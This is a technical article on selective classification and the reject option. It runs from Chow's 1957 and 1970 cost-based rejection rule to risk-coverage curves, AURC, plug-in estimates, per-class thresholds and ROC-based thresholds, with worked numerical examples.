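# Selective Prediction and the Reject Option in Machine Learning

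## Classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier assigns one of K labels to an input, such as a digit to a scanned character or a diagnosis to a medical image. An ordinary classifier returns a label for every input. A classifier with a reject option may instead return nothing, in which case the operator usually sends the input to a person. Researchers call this abstaining or rejecting. The classifier aims to make fewer errors on the inputs it labels, in exchange for leaving some unlabelled. C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off in papers published in 1957 and 1970. El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification" for it in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), and the broader term "selective prediction" also covers tasks other than classification.

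The 2000 United States census used a system of this kind. Scanners and character-recognition software turned handwritten forms into data. Route Fifty's *Advanced OCR system will capture Census 2000* (1998) describes how the software graded each result as high-confidence or low-confidence. High-confidence results went straight to further processing, while a data-entry worker checked the low-confidence ones and corrected them if necessary. The system processed 152 million forms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census 2000 Data Capture* (2004), which also quotes the builder, Lockheed Martin, as claiming accuracy of 99% or higher per question on live census data, with nearly 80% of the data captured automatically. These are a contractor's figures about its own product, but they usefully include both the accuracy and the share of the work done by machine. Either number alone would mean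 little, because a system that sends all but the clearest digits to a clerk can be almost perfectly accurate and save hardly any labour.

A grade of "high" or "low" confidence normally comes from comparing a number with a cut-off. For an input x, each label k has a posterior probability p_k(x), the true probability that k is the right label given x. For example, a smudged digit might be a 7 with probability 0.60, a 1 with probability 0.35 and something else with probability 0.05. We can't observe these probabilities, so a model estimates them from labelled examples, sometimes badly. A confidence score s(x) is any number that the system attaches to its prediction for x. The most common choice is the largest estimated probability, which would be about 0.60 for the smudged digit if the estimates were accurate. The system gives its prediction if s(x) is at least a threshold τ and abstains otherwise.

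### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The predictor f maps each input to a label, and the selector g maps each input to 1 (give the prediction) or 0 (withhold it). With a confidence score s and a threshold τ, g(x) = 1 when s(x) ≥ τ and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

Two quantities describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it gives a prediction:

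φ(f, g) = E[g(x)]

Selective risk is the error rate among those predictions:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ(f, g)

Here y is the correct label, ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over the population from which inputs and labels come. Dividing by φ makes R the error rate on answered inputs only and leaves R undefined for a system that answers nothing. If g(x) = 1 for every x, R is the ordinary error rate. In practice, one estimates φ and R by counting on a labelled test set. For example, a form reader that answers 8,000 of 10,000 test forms and gets 80 of those wrong has an estimated coverage of 80% and an estimated selective risk of 1%.

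### Ten predictions

In this invented example, a classifier makes ten predictions, sorted from most to least confident, and gets the fourth, eighth and tenth wrong. Each row shows what happens when the threshold is just low enough to accept that prediction.

| Rank | Score | Correct? | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | yes | 20% | 0 | 0% |
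| 3 | 0.96 | yes | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.93 | no | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.89 | yes | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.84 | yes | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.77 | yes | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.69 | no | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.60 | yes | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.52 | no | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the last column against the fourth. It stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25%, falls to 14.3% at 70% coverage, jumps back to 25%, dips slightly, and ends at 30%, the classifier's error rate when it answers everything.

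A stricter threshold does not always lower the error rate. At τ = 0.75, this classifier gives seven answers, one of them wrong. Raising τ to 0.90 withholds three more answers, all correct, so one of the remaining four is wrong and the selective risk rises from 14.3% to 25%.

The general condition is easy to derive. Let e(u) be the error rate of the predictions that sit at position u in the confidence ordering, with u running from 0 (most confident) to 1. Selective risk at coverage φ is the average of e over everything accepted:

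R(φ) = (1/φ) ∫₀^φ e(u) du

Differentiating the risk R(φ) with respect to coverage φ gives dR/dφ = (e(φ) − R(φ)) / φ, where e(φ) is the error probability of the predictions at the margin of acceptance. Lowering the coverage a little therefore lowers the risk only if the predictions at the margin are worse than the average accepted prediction. If the score ranks inputs in the true order of their probability of error, e(φ) never decreases as coverage grows, so lowering the coverage never raises the population risk. In a measured curve, the risk can rise as coverage falls either because the score orders inputs badly or by chance, since even a prediction with a 95% probability of being right is sometimes wrong. Ten test cases are too few to distinguish these causes. Even with a large test set, the same problem occurs at the lowest coverages, where the risk is computed from only a handful of answers.

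### The area under the curve

To compare confidence scores, people want one number per curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. On a test set of n predictions with distinct scores it is the mean of the n selective risks:

AURC = (1/n) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)

where Rᵢ is the error rate among the i most confident predictions. In the example the ten risks add up to about 1.532, so the AURC is about 0.153. Lower is better. One can read the number as the error rate to expect if somebody picked the coverage at random, with every level equally likely.

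Reordering the same ten predictions shows how much the AURC can vary. With the three errors ranked last, the risk stays at zero up to 70% coverage and the AURC is 0.065, the lowest any score can achieve for this classifier. With the three errors ranked first, the AURC is 0.629. If the system rejects in random order, the expected risk equals the overall error rate at every coverage, so the expected AURC here is 0.30. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this baseline for its own scores. All of these curves end at the same point because the order doesn't matter at full coverage.

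AURC therefore depends on both how many errors the classifier makes and how well the score ranks them last. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) disputes that averaging selective risks over thresholds is a sound summary. Papers also compute AURC differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the coverage range, from 1/n to 1. This gives 0.154 for the ten predictions, or 0.138 without the division. The difference shrinks on a large test set, but AURC values from two papers are comparable only if both computed them the same way.

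Real curves are smoother than the toy one. Geifman and his co-authors plotted the curve of a neural network on 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Their confidence score was the softmax response, the largest class probability that the network outputs. The selective risk rose steadily from about 0.06 at half coverage to about 0.29 at full coverage. The network made about 2,900 errors, and only about 300 of them were in the more confident half. The other half contained about 2,600 errors and 2,400 correct answers. A person who took over that half would spend nearly half of the effort on images the network had already classified correctly, which selective risk doesn't measure.

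### Three ways to pose the problem

There are three standard formulations for choosing an operating point on a risk-coverage curve. The last column of the table shows each one applied to the ten predictions.

| Formulation | The user fixes | The system should | Ten predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | a cost c per abstention, where an error costs 1 and a correct answer 0 | minimise φ·R + c·(1 − φ) | c = 0.3: answer seven; c = 0.2: answer three |
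| Bounded-improvement | a cap r* on selective risk | maximise φ subject to R ≤ r* | r* = 15%: answer seven; r* = 10%: answer three |
| Bounded-coverage | a floor φ* under coverage | minimise R subject to φ ≥ φ* | φ* = 80%: answer nine; φ* = 50%: answer seven |

The cost-based version is the natural choice when the costs of errors and referrals can be measured in the same unit. If a misread form costs a dollar to correct and having a clerk check it costs five cents, c is 0.05. Often no such costs are available, as in the example of disengaging a car's autopilot in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). The results can also be sensitive to c. In the example, lowering c from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the number of answers from seven to three. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, found the same sensitivity in simulations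 with two-class problems, where the assumed costs of abstaining had a large effect on how many cases went unclassified, and proposed the two bounded models for that reason.

The cap on risk suits a setting such as medical testing, where a user can state a tolerable level of error and wants as few undecided cases as possible. The floor on coverage suits an office with limited staff. Pietraszek reasons that if cases arrive at a constant rate and an expert can handle only some fraction of them, the classifier may abstain on at most that fraction. If 10,000 forms arrive each hour and clerks can clear 2,000, the minimum coverage φ* is 80%.

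Sources differ on who first posed the bounded-coverage problem. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, wrote that they knew of no earlier formal definition. But Pietraszek's bounded-abstention model is the same problem for two classes, and *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with solving classification both under a limit on the abstention rate and under a fixed cost.

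Franc and his co-authors prove that, when the true probabilities are known, the three formulations share one form of optimal strategy. Define the conditional risk r(x) as the probability that the prediction for x is wrong. If every error has a loss of 1, the predictor should choose the most probable label, so that r(x) = 1 − max p_k(x). The selector should then accept x if r(x) is below some threshold and reject it if r(x) is above. Inputs exactly on the threshold may need to be accepted or rejected at random. For example, if a fifth of all inputs share the same r(x) and only some of them are needed to reach the minimum coverage, r(x) can't determine which ones to accept. This is why El-Yaniv and Wiener let g(x), the probability of answering, be any number between 0 and 1.

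Only the threshold differs between the formulations. In the cost-based one it is c, as Chow had shown by 1970. In the other two it depends on how r(x) is distributed over the inputs, and in practice practitioners tune it on data.

The score therefore does not have to be a probability. Any s(x) that ranks inputs correctly from safest to riskiest gives the same selector once the threshold is adjusted to match. Squaring all ten scores in the example changes none of the selective risks. Setting the threshold directly from a cost c does require accurate probabilities, which many models do not provide.

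### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

A prediction can be unreliable for two different reasons. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection.

An input is ambiguous when the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label in that region, even though it has seen similar inputs. Sometimes the observed features do not determine the label. A stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 could be either digit, and more training examples would only confirm that the odds are even. In other cases the relation is definite but the model is too simple to express it, as when a straight line has to separate two classes whose true boundary is curved. More data of the same kind does not help there either. A good estimate of the posterior will show the uncertainty about the stroke, since the true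 posterior is near one half, but the straight-line model may report high confidence on inputs it misclassifies because the problem is in the model itself.

An input is novel when it is too different from anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues list the usual causes: training sets that do not cover every situation, faulty sensors, inputs designed to mislead the classifier, and gradual change in the world after training. For the form reader, a novel input could be a coffee stain in the box for a digit or a numeral from a script absent from the training forms.

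A model of the posterior alone does little to detect novel inputs. The ten probabilities p_0(x) to p_9(x) must add up to one for any x, so even a coffee stain gets a full set of digit probabilities, and one of them may be large. The density of the inputs, meaning how common inputs like x are in the training data, would reveal the stain, but the posterior is conditional on x and carries no information about density. A system can add a second model that filters out inputs from sparsely populated regions before they reach the classifier. This filter can miss ambiguous inputs, however, since the stroke between 1 and 7 may be common in the training data. A single joint model of inputs and labels could in principle handle both cases, but Hendrickx and colleagues point out that it is hard to estimate when inputs have many features.

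The theory of the reject option is mostly about ambiguity. El-Yaniv and Wiener observed in 2010 that most rejection mechanisms were based on ambiguity or lack of confidence. The definitions of coverage and selective risk have a similar emphasis, because both are averages over one population, which learning theory usually takes to be the source of the training examples. Inputs of a kind that this population never produces affect neither average. Test sets have the same limitation. If a digit classifier's test set comes from the same source as its training set, it will contain few coffee stains or none, so a good risk-coverage curve is evidence about how the classifier handles doubtful digits but almost no evidence about how it handles stains.

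## 1957 to 1970: Chow's rule for when to reject

As offices automated in the 1950s, their machines needed to read the figures printed on cheques and other documents. C. K. Chow worked on this problem at the Burroughs Corporation's research centre in Pennsylvania. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered a machine that reads numerals and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink. Agrawala (1977) reprinted that paper for engineers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, alongside Chow's second paper, from 1970.

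Each printed character passes a magnet and then the machine's read head, which produces an electrical signal. A delay line samples the signal at several points, and these voltages form the input x. In the simplest design, the recogniser has one channel for each character, which adds up the voltages using weights that match that character's ideal signal. The recogniser chooses the character whose channel has the highest output. This works perfectly if the printing is perfect and the electronics add no noise. Otherwise, two channels may have nearly equal outputs, and a natural safeguard is to reject when the second-highest output exceeds some fixed fraction of the highest. Chow pointed out that this was only one of many possible rules and set out to find the best one.

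Chow took his method from the statistician Abraham Wald's decision theory, which assigns a loss to every outcome and looks for the rule with the lowest average loss. Chow assumed that the designer knows how often each character occurs and how likely each list of voltages is for each character. Bayes' theorem turns these into the posterior probabilities p_k(x).

### Comparing two expected costs

Suppose an error costs 1, a correct answer costs 0 and abstaining costs c. If the machine answers with label k, it is wrong with probability 1 − p_k(x), so that is also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is the most probable label, at an expected cost of 1 − max p_k(x). Abstaining costs c whatever the true label is. The machine should therefore answer when 1 − max p_k(x) ≤ c, which gives Chow's rule:

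answer with the most probable label if max p_k(x) ≥ 1 − c, and abstain otherwise.

When the two options have the same expected loss, either will do. The rule chooses the option with the lower expected loss for every input, so no other rule can have a lower average loss.

The smudged digit from the previous section was a 7 with probability 0.60 and a 1 with probability 0.35. At c = 0.05 the threshold is 0.95, so the machine should reject the digit. At c = 0.5 it should answer 7, since the expected loss from answering is 0.40 and the loss from rejecting is 0.5.

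Suppose a second digit is a 7 with probability 0.60 and each of eight other digits with probability 0.05. The answer 7 is wrong 40% of the time for both digits, so when all errors are equally bad, the right decision is the same for both. But a test that compares the runner-up with the winner treats them very differently, because the ratio of the runner-up's probability to the winner's is 0.58 for the first digit and 0.08 for the second. Chow analyzed two models of noise and found that the runner-up test on channel outputs was not optimal for either.

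As c falls towards 0, the threshold rises towards 1, and the machine answers only when a single character could have produced the signal. Chow called this an error-free system. It is possible only if the noise is limited enough that some signals can come from only one character. He suggested using the share of such signals to measure how well a typeface and its printing keep the characters apart.

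The machine should answer every input if the loss c for abstaining is greater than (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The K posterior probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K and the expected loss of the best answer is at most (K − 1)/K. This limit is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten digits. It is also the probability that a blind guess is wrong when all K labels are equally likely.

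### Unequal costs

The scale from 0 to 1 is a convenience. Suppose instead that an error costs e, abstaining costs a and a correct answer costs b, with b < a < e. Write m for max p_k(x). Answering has an expected cost of m·b + (1 − m)·e, and this is no more than a when

m ≥ (e − a)/(e − b).

Chow gave this threshold in 1957. It reduces to 1 − c, as before, when e = 1, a = c and b = 0. Any such set of costs is equivalent to a single abstention cost on the standard scale, c = (a − b)/(e − b).

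A cost can also be negative, meaning a gain. Some multiple-choice tests with five options award one point for a right answer, deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong one and give nothing for a blank. Then e = 0.25, a = 0 and b = −1, and the threshold is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. A candidate who can rule out even one option should answer, while blind guessing gains nothing on average. Researchers have since used the same formula to set scoring rules for language models.

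So far every error has cost the same, but Chow's general treatment allows a different cost for each kind of mistake. He gave the example that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. Let w_ij be the cost of answering j when the truth is i, and w_i0 the cost of abstaining when the truth is i. For each possible answer j the machine computes the expected cost

C_j(x) = Σ_i w_ij · p_i(x),

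and it computes C_0(x) for abstaining in the same way. It then picks whichever option has the smallest expected cost.

In a medical example with invented costs, p is the probability that a patient has a disease, and abstaining means ordering a further test.

| Decision | Cost if the patient is ill | Cost if the patient is healthy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Healthy" | 100 | 0 | 100p |
| "Ill" | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |
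| Further test | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Declaring a patient healthy has the lowest expected cost when p is below 0.04, and declaring the patient ill has the lowest when p is above 0.60. Patients in between get the test. This region is lopsided because a missed disease costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and a single threshold on the largest posterior can't reproduce it. Patients with p = 0.05 and p = 0.95 both have a largest posterior of 0.95, but declaring the first healthy has an expected cost of 5, while declaring the second ill has an expected cost of 0.5, so only the first needs the test.

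The rule may not even choose the most probable label. If the test cost 8 instead of 4, the thresholds would be 0.08 and 0.20, and the rule would label a patient with a 30% chance of the disease "ill" although he is probably healthy.

The cost of abstaining can also depend on the true class. Suppose the delay for a test costs 14 for an ill patient and 4 for a healthy one. The expected cost of testing is then 4 + 10p, and the range of p in which a test is worthwhile shrinks to about 0.044 to 0.30.

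### Counting errors without labels

In his second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out how errors and rejects trade off against each other as c changes. Let ρ(c) be the reject rate of Chow's rule, which is 1 minus the coverage, and let ε(c) be the share of all inputs that the rule answers wrongly. Selective risk is the error rate on answered inputs only, so it equals ε/(1 − ρ).

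Lower the abstention cost slightly, from c to c − Δ. The rule now rejects some extra inputs, whose probability of error lies between c − Δ and c. If these inputs make up a share δ of the total, then rejecting them removes between (c − Δ)·δ and c·δ of errors. As Δ shrinks to zero, the two limits meet:

dε/dρ = −c

The slope of the curve of errors against rejects is therefore minus the abstention cost c. At c = 0.5 the machine rejects two inputs for each additional error it avoids, and at c = 0.05 it rejects twenty. Chow noted that this agrees with engineers' experience that removing the last few errors takes an excessive number of rejects.

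Adding up these small steps from 0 to c, and integrating by parts, gives the error rate itself:

ε(c) = ∫₀^c ρ(t) dt − c·ρ(c)

The right side of the equation contains only reject rates. The rule's expected cost, ε(c) + c·ρ(c), is the area under the reject curve from 0 to c. Setting c to 1 gives the error rate with no reject option, because the rule then rejects nothing.

This lets one calculate a reading machine's error rate without the slow and expensive work of comparing its output with the documents. Rejects are easy to count because the machine produces them explicitly, so one can run it on unlabelled documents, record the reject rate at each threshold and calculate the error rate from those rates.

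The right-hand side of the formula equals the average of 1 − max p_k(x) over the answered inputs, multiplied by the coverage, so it adds up error probabilities that the machine has already calculated. Fukunaga and Kessell, in a 1973 paper that Agrawala also reprinted, showed that when those probabilities are correct, averaging them gives a less noisy estimate than counting errors. This is because each probability is between 0 and 0.5 in a two-class problem, whereas an error count adds up zeros and ones. If the true error rate is 10%, their formulas imply that counting needs more than twice as many test cases for the same precision.

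When the probabilities are wrong, the method fails, and the reject counts give no warning. A model that assigns probability 1 to its answer for every input rejects nothing at any positive rejection threshold, so the formula gives an error rate of zero however many inputs the model misclassifies. Fukunaga and Kessell found a less extreme case in 1972. They simulated classes with normal distributions, using spreads taken from measurements of the letters A and B, and built the classifier from a limited number of samples. The error rate they calculated from the rejects was far below the classifier's actual error rate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proves that Chow's rule also no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejects once the posteriors contain errors.

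Chow proposed using the mismatch to test a model of the distributions. A designer who assumes a form for them can calculate the error-reject curve it implies and compare that with the curve measured on labelled data. If the curves differ, the model needs revising.

### Two overlapping classes

Chow illustrated these results with two equally likely classes and a single measurement x that is normally distributed in each class. If the variance is 1 and the means are −1 and +1, the ratio of the positive class's posterior to the negative class's is e^(2x). The positive class is therefore more likely when x is above 0, and the largest posterior is 1/(1 + e^(−2|x|)).

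At c = 0.2 the rule requires a largest posterior of at least 0.8, or odds of four to one. This happens when 2|x| ≥ ln 4, or |x| ≥ 0.693, so the machine rejects everything between −0.693 and 0.693. By symmetry, we need only consider the class with mean +1. The chance that x falls in the reject region is Φ(−0.307) − Φ(−1.693) = 0.334, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that x falls below −0.693 and is misclassified is Φ(−1.693) = 0.045. The selective risk is 0.045/0.666, or about 6.8%.

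| Cost c | Reject when \|x\| is below | Reject rate | Errors, share of all inputs | Selective risk | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.159 |
| 0.4 | 0.203 | 9.8% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 0.154 |
| 0.3 | 0.424 | 20.5% | 7.7% | 9.7% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 0.693 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 1.099 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.070 |
| 0.05 | 1.472 | 67.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.040 |

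A machine that always answers has an expected cost of 0.159 at any c. At c = 0.2, the reject option lowers this by about 30%, to 0.112. The machine would have answered about two thirds of the rejected inputs correctly.

The rows show the slope. Lowering c from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 12.9 points of rejects and removes 3.2 points of errors. That is 0.25 errors removed per added reject, which lies between the two costs. Lowering c from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 15.4 points of rejects but removes only 1.1 points of errors.

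In every row the selective risk is also below c. Chow proved that this always holds. Each input the machine answers has an error probability of at most c, so the average can't exceed c. The gap is often large. At c = 0.2, the least certain accepted inputs are wrong 20% of the time, but most are wrong much less often.

Exact calculations like these are often impractical when x has many dimensions. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived upper limits on the error and reject rates for such cases. In a two-class problem, the error rate without rejection is at most half the equivocation, which is the average uncertainty about the class, in bits, that remains after seeing x. With Chow's rule, the error rate is at most c/H(c) times the equivocation, where H(c) = −c·log₂c − (1 − c)·log₂(1 − c). At c = 0.2, this factor is about 0.28. Hellman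 and Raviv also showed that the reject rate is at most the error rate without rejection divided by c. This limit can be very loose. In the example above, it is 79%, while the true reject rate is 33.4%.

### One strategy for three problems

Many users can't name a cost c, which is why the previous section also listed a cap on selective risk and a floor under coverage. In 1957 Chow also looked for the lowest error rate at a given reject rate, and proved that the answer is again a threshold on the largest posterior, set to produce that reject rate. At a fixed reject rate, minimising the error rate minimises selective risk, so this is very nearly the bounded-coverage problem, which sets a floor under coverage. Chow's result holds for any number of classes, which gives him a good claim to priority over the later authors.

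The solution that Franc and colleagues proved for all three problems also holds when different errors have different losses. The predictor is then the Bayes classifier, which gives each input the label with the lowest expected loss, and the conditional risk r(x) is that expected loss.

For any fixed selector g, the Bayes classifier is an optimal predictor in all three problems. Coverage depends only on g, so replacing the predictor f with the Bayes classifier doesn't change it. The replacement also can't raise the expected loss on any answered input, so it can't raise the selective risk.

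With a floor under coverage, the selector makes the fewest errors by accepting inputs in order of increasing r(x) until it reaches the required share. With a cap r* on selective risk, the condition R ≤ r* means that r(x) − r* must average to at most zero over the accepted inputs, so accepting inputs with r(x) below r* allows the selector to accept some with r(x) above it. It covers the most inputs by accepting them in the same order until accepting more would push the average above zero. The threshold on r(x) is therefore usually higher than the cap. In the example with two normal classes, a 6.8% cap on selective risk, a cost of 0.2 and a coverage floor of 66.6% all give the same selector, which accepts inputs with an error probability of up to 20%.

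When many inputs have exactly the same r(x), a threshold on r(x) must accept all of them or none, as another of Chow's examples from 1970 shows. Two classes are equally likely. In the first, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and in the second it is uniform between 0.5 and 2.5. Outside the overlap, the class is certain. Between 0.5 and 1, which contains 37.5% of all inputs, the first class has a posterior of 2/3, so r(x) = 1/3 throughout. Accepting the whole overlap gives full coverage with 12.5% errors, and rejecting it gives 62.5% coverage with no errors.

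Suppose the user wants at least 80% coverage. Accepting the whole overlap causes more errors than necessary, and rejecting all of it gives too little coverage. Franc and colleagues' selector accepts every input below the threshold and accepts those exactly on it with probability q. Here the overlap contains 37.5% of all inputs, and the selector has to accept 17.5% of all inputs from it, so q = 0.467. Coverage is then exactly 80% and selective risk is 7.3%. If the user instead caps selective risk at 5%, q is 0.294 and coverage is 73.5%, 11 points more than with the whole overlap rejected.

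Chow had noted that randomising would fill the gap between his two points, and the theorem makes randomising part of the general solution. In this example, though, the machine could get the same coverage and risk without randomising, by accepting the inputs between 0.5 and 0.733 and rejecting the rest of the overlap. Randomising is necessary only when a single value of x is so common that the user needs to accept some of its occurrences and reject others, for example when x consists of a few yes-or-no answers on a form. Two people with identical forms may then get different treatment. The cost-based problem never requires randomising, because answering and abstaining both cost c for an input exactly on the threshold.

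## 1990 to 2006: Rejecting with estimated probabilities

Chow's proof assumes that the designer knows the posterior probabilities exactly, which nobody building a real system does. The usual remedy is the plug-in rule: estimate the posteriors from labelled examples, then apply Chow's rule as though the estimates were true. If p̂_k(x) is the estimate of p_k(x), the rule is:

answer with the label that has the largest p̂_k(x) if max p̂_k(x) ≥ 1 − c, and abstain otherwise.

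A simple way to estimate the posterior is to find the training examples closest to x and count their labels. If 17 of the 21 nearest examples are sevens, the estimated probability of a 7 is 17/21, or 0.81. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, credits Martin Hellman with first using this estimate in a reject rule, in 1970. The estimate approaches the true posterior as both the training set and the number of neighbours grow, but with 21 neighbours it is noisy. At c = 0.2, the machine answers when at least 17 neighbours agree. Suppose the neighbours are close enough to x to have the same posterior. If the most probable label has a true probability of 0.7, the machine should reject, but 17 or more neighbours will have that label about 20% of the time. If the true probability is 0.9, the machine should answer, but fewer than 17 neighbours will have that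 label about 5% of the time.

A designer who doesn't trust the estimates can ignore the formula 1 − c and choose the threshold by counting errors and rejects on labelled data. These data have to be separate from the training set, because some nearest-neighbour scores equal 1 for every training example. The search also needs a cost per reject or a cap on rejects, because accuracy on answered inputs alone can favour a threshold that rejects nearly everything. Dalitz shows that under Chow's rule this accuracy approaches 100% as the threshold approaches 1. *A Method for Improving Classification Reliability of Multi-layer Perceptrons* (1995) set the threshold from a trained neural network's measured behaviour and tested the method on about 300,000 printed and handwritten characters.

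### A second network to judge the first

A neural network that reads digits produces ten outputs, one per digit, and the largest is the obvious confidence score. The other nine might also help, for example by showing that another digit scored almost as high. In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson (1992) tested whether a second network could use them. They worked at NIST, the US standards institute, on a system that cut handwritten forms into single characters and classified each one.

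Garris and Wilson's first method was a threshold on the classifier's largest output. The second was another network, trained to predict from all ten outputs whether the classification was wrong. They ran the classifier on 2,100 forms containing up to 273,000 digits, then trained the second network on 7,500 of its errors and 7,500 of its correct answers. They then applied both methods to all 2,100 forms, expecting the second network to perform better.

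| Share rejected (approx.) | Accuracy on accepted digits, threshold | Accuracy on accepted digits, second network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| 21% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| 30% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| 52% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 92% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

The second network and the threshold performed almost equally up to about 15% rejection, and the threshold was slightly better after that. The gap was largest among the digits each method rated safest. The safest 1% according to the second network contained 4.6% errors, while the safest 2% according to the threshold contained 0.4%.

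The second network also had an advantage in this test because its 15,000 training examples came from the same forms, which makes its failure more convincing. The threshold needed far less computation, with one comparison per digit instead of the second network's two matrix multiplications.

Garris and Wilson blamed the strongly non-linear function that produces the classifier's outputs. When the classifier is right, this function usually pushes the winning output close to 1 and the other nine close to 0, so those nine carry almost no information about whether the answer is correct. In a plot of 1,264 characters, the second network's output closely mirrored the winning output, falling where it rose, so the network had apparently relearned the threshold. They suggested training a rejection network on the classifier's inputs instead, which the output function has not distorted, but left that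 experiment for future work. From 2019 onwards, other researchers compared thresholds with trained selectors on much larger networks.

The table also shows that rejecting more digits soon brings little further benefit. About 40% of the first tenth of digits rejected by the threshold were errors, compared with 9% of the next tenth and only 2% of the next three tenths. Some of the remaining errors probably came from the earlier stage that separates the characters. In one example, the system cut a handwritten 4 into two pieces, which the classifier read as a 6 and a 1. None of the ten outputs represents half a digit, so a high winning output is weak evidence that the system cut the character out properly.

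### One threshold for each class

The error in a probability estimate can differ between classes. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to every input it labels A but is right on 70% of them, and gives 0.7 to every input it labels B but is right on 90%. It assigns each label to half of the inputs. The cost of abstaining is 0.2, so Chow's threshold is 0.8.

| Inputs answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Expected cost |
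|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 20% | 0.20 |
| A only (one threshold, 0.8) | 50% | 30% | 0.25 |
| B only (threshold 0.95 for A, 0.6 for B) | 50% | 10% | 0.15 |

The single threshold accepts the wrong group, and the system does worse than it would with no reject option. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that accepts B also accepts A, but using two thresholds solves the problem.

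*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, by Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, develops this idea for any number of classes. They illustrate it with two bell-shaped classes whose estimated posteriors are accurate except where the classes overlap. There, the estimate for one class is too high, so Chow's rule accepts some inputs it should reject, and the estimate for the other is too low, so the rule rejects some it should accept. Raising the first class's threshold and lowering the second's produces exactly the same reject region as the true posteriors.

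They also proved that for any reject rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold, since setting them all equal gives Chow's rule. The best set can be strictly more accurate when the probability estimates contain errors. However, class thresholds can't fix bad ranking within a class. If some predictions of class A scored 0.9 are correct 95% of the time and others 45%, no threshold for A can separate them.

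Fumera and colleagues search for the thresholds, starting with values so low that the system rejects nothing. At each step they try raising each threshold by various amounts and keep the change that gains the most accuracy per additional reject. They stop when any further gain would exceed the cap on rejects. The search may not find the best thresholds.

They tested it on satellite-style optical and radar measurements of farmland near Feltwell in England. The classifier had to assign each pixel to one of five classes, such as potatoes or bare soil. Using a separate threshold for each class gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at reject rates up to 20%, both for a nearest-neighbour classifier and for a neural network. But they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds will nearly always fit a fixed sample better than one, so the experiment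 is weak evidence of how they would perform on new fields.

New data matter because each threshold depends only on the examples that the classifier assigns to its class. With 1,000 labelled examples and ten equally common classes, that is about 100 examples per threshold. If accuracy is near 90%, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about 1 percentage point on 1,000 examples and 3 points on 100. Reducing the standard error for each class to 1 point would take about 10,000 examples, and a class that makes up 1% of predictions would still have only about 100 of them.

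### Reading two thresholds off a ROC curve

With two classes, a system can give each input a score that is higher for inputs that look positive, such as patients who seem ill. The system answers "positive" above an upper threshold, "negative" below a lower one, and abstains in between. It can choose both thresholds from its measured error rates. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positive inputs that score above a threshold against the share of negative inputs that do, as the threshold moves.

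Lowering the upper threshold slightly turns some rejects into positive answers. Each one that is truly positive saves the abstention cost c, and each one that is truly negative adds 1 − c. If a share π of all inputs is positive, these effects balance where the slope of the ROC curve is

(1 − π)/π · (1 − c)/c.

The same argument for the lower threshold gives a slope of (1 − π)/π · c/(1 − c). With equally common classes and c = 0.2, the slopes are 4 and 0.25.

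The slope at a given score is the number of times more common that score is among positives than among negatives. Multiplying it by π/(1 − π) gives the odds that an input with that score is positive, so a slope of 4 here means odds of four to one, which is what Chow's rule requires at c = 0.2. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (Santos-Pereira and Pires, 2005) connected the ROC approach with a generalised form of Chow's rule. Unlike Chow's rule, the ROC method counts how often each score occurs in each class, so it can set thresholds from costs when the scores rank inputs well but are not accurate probabilities.

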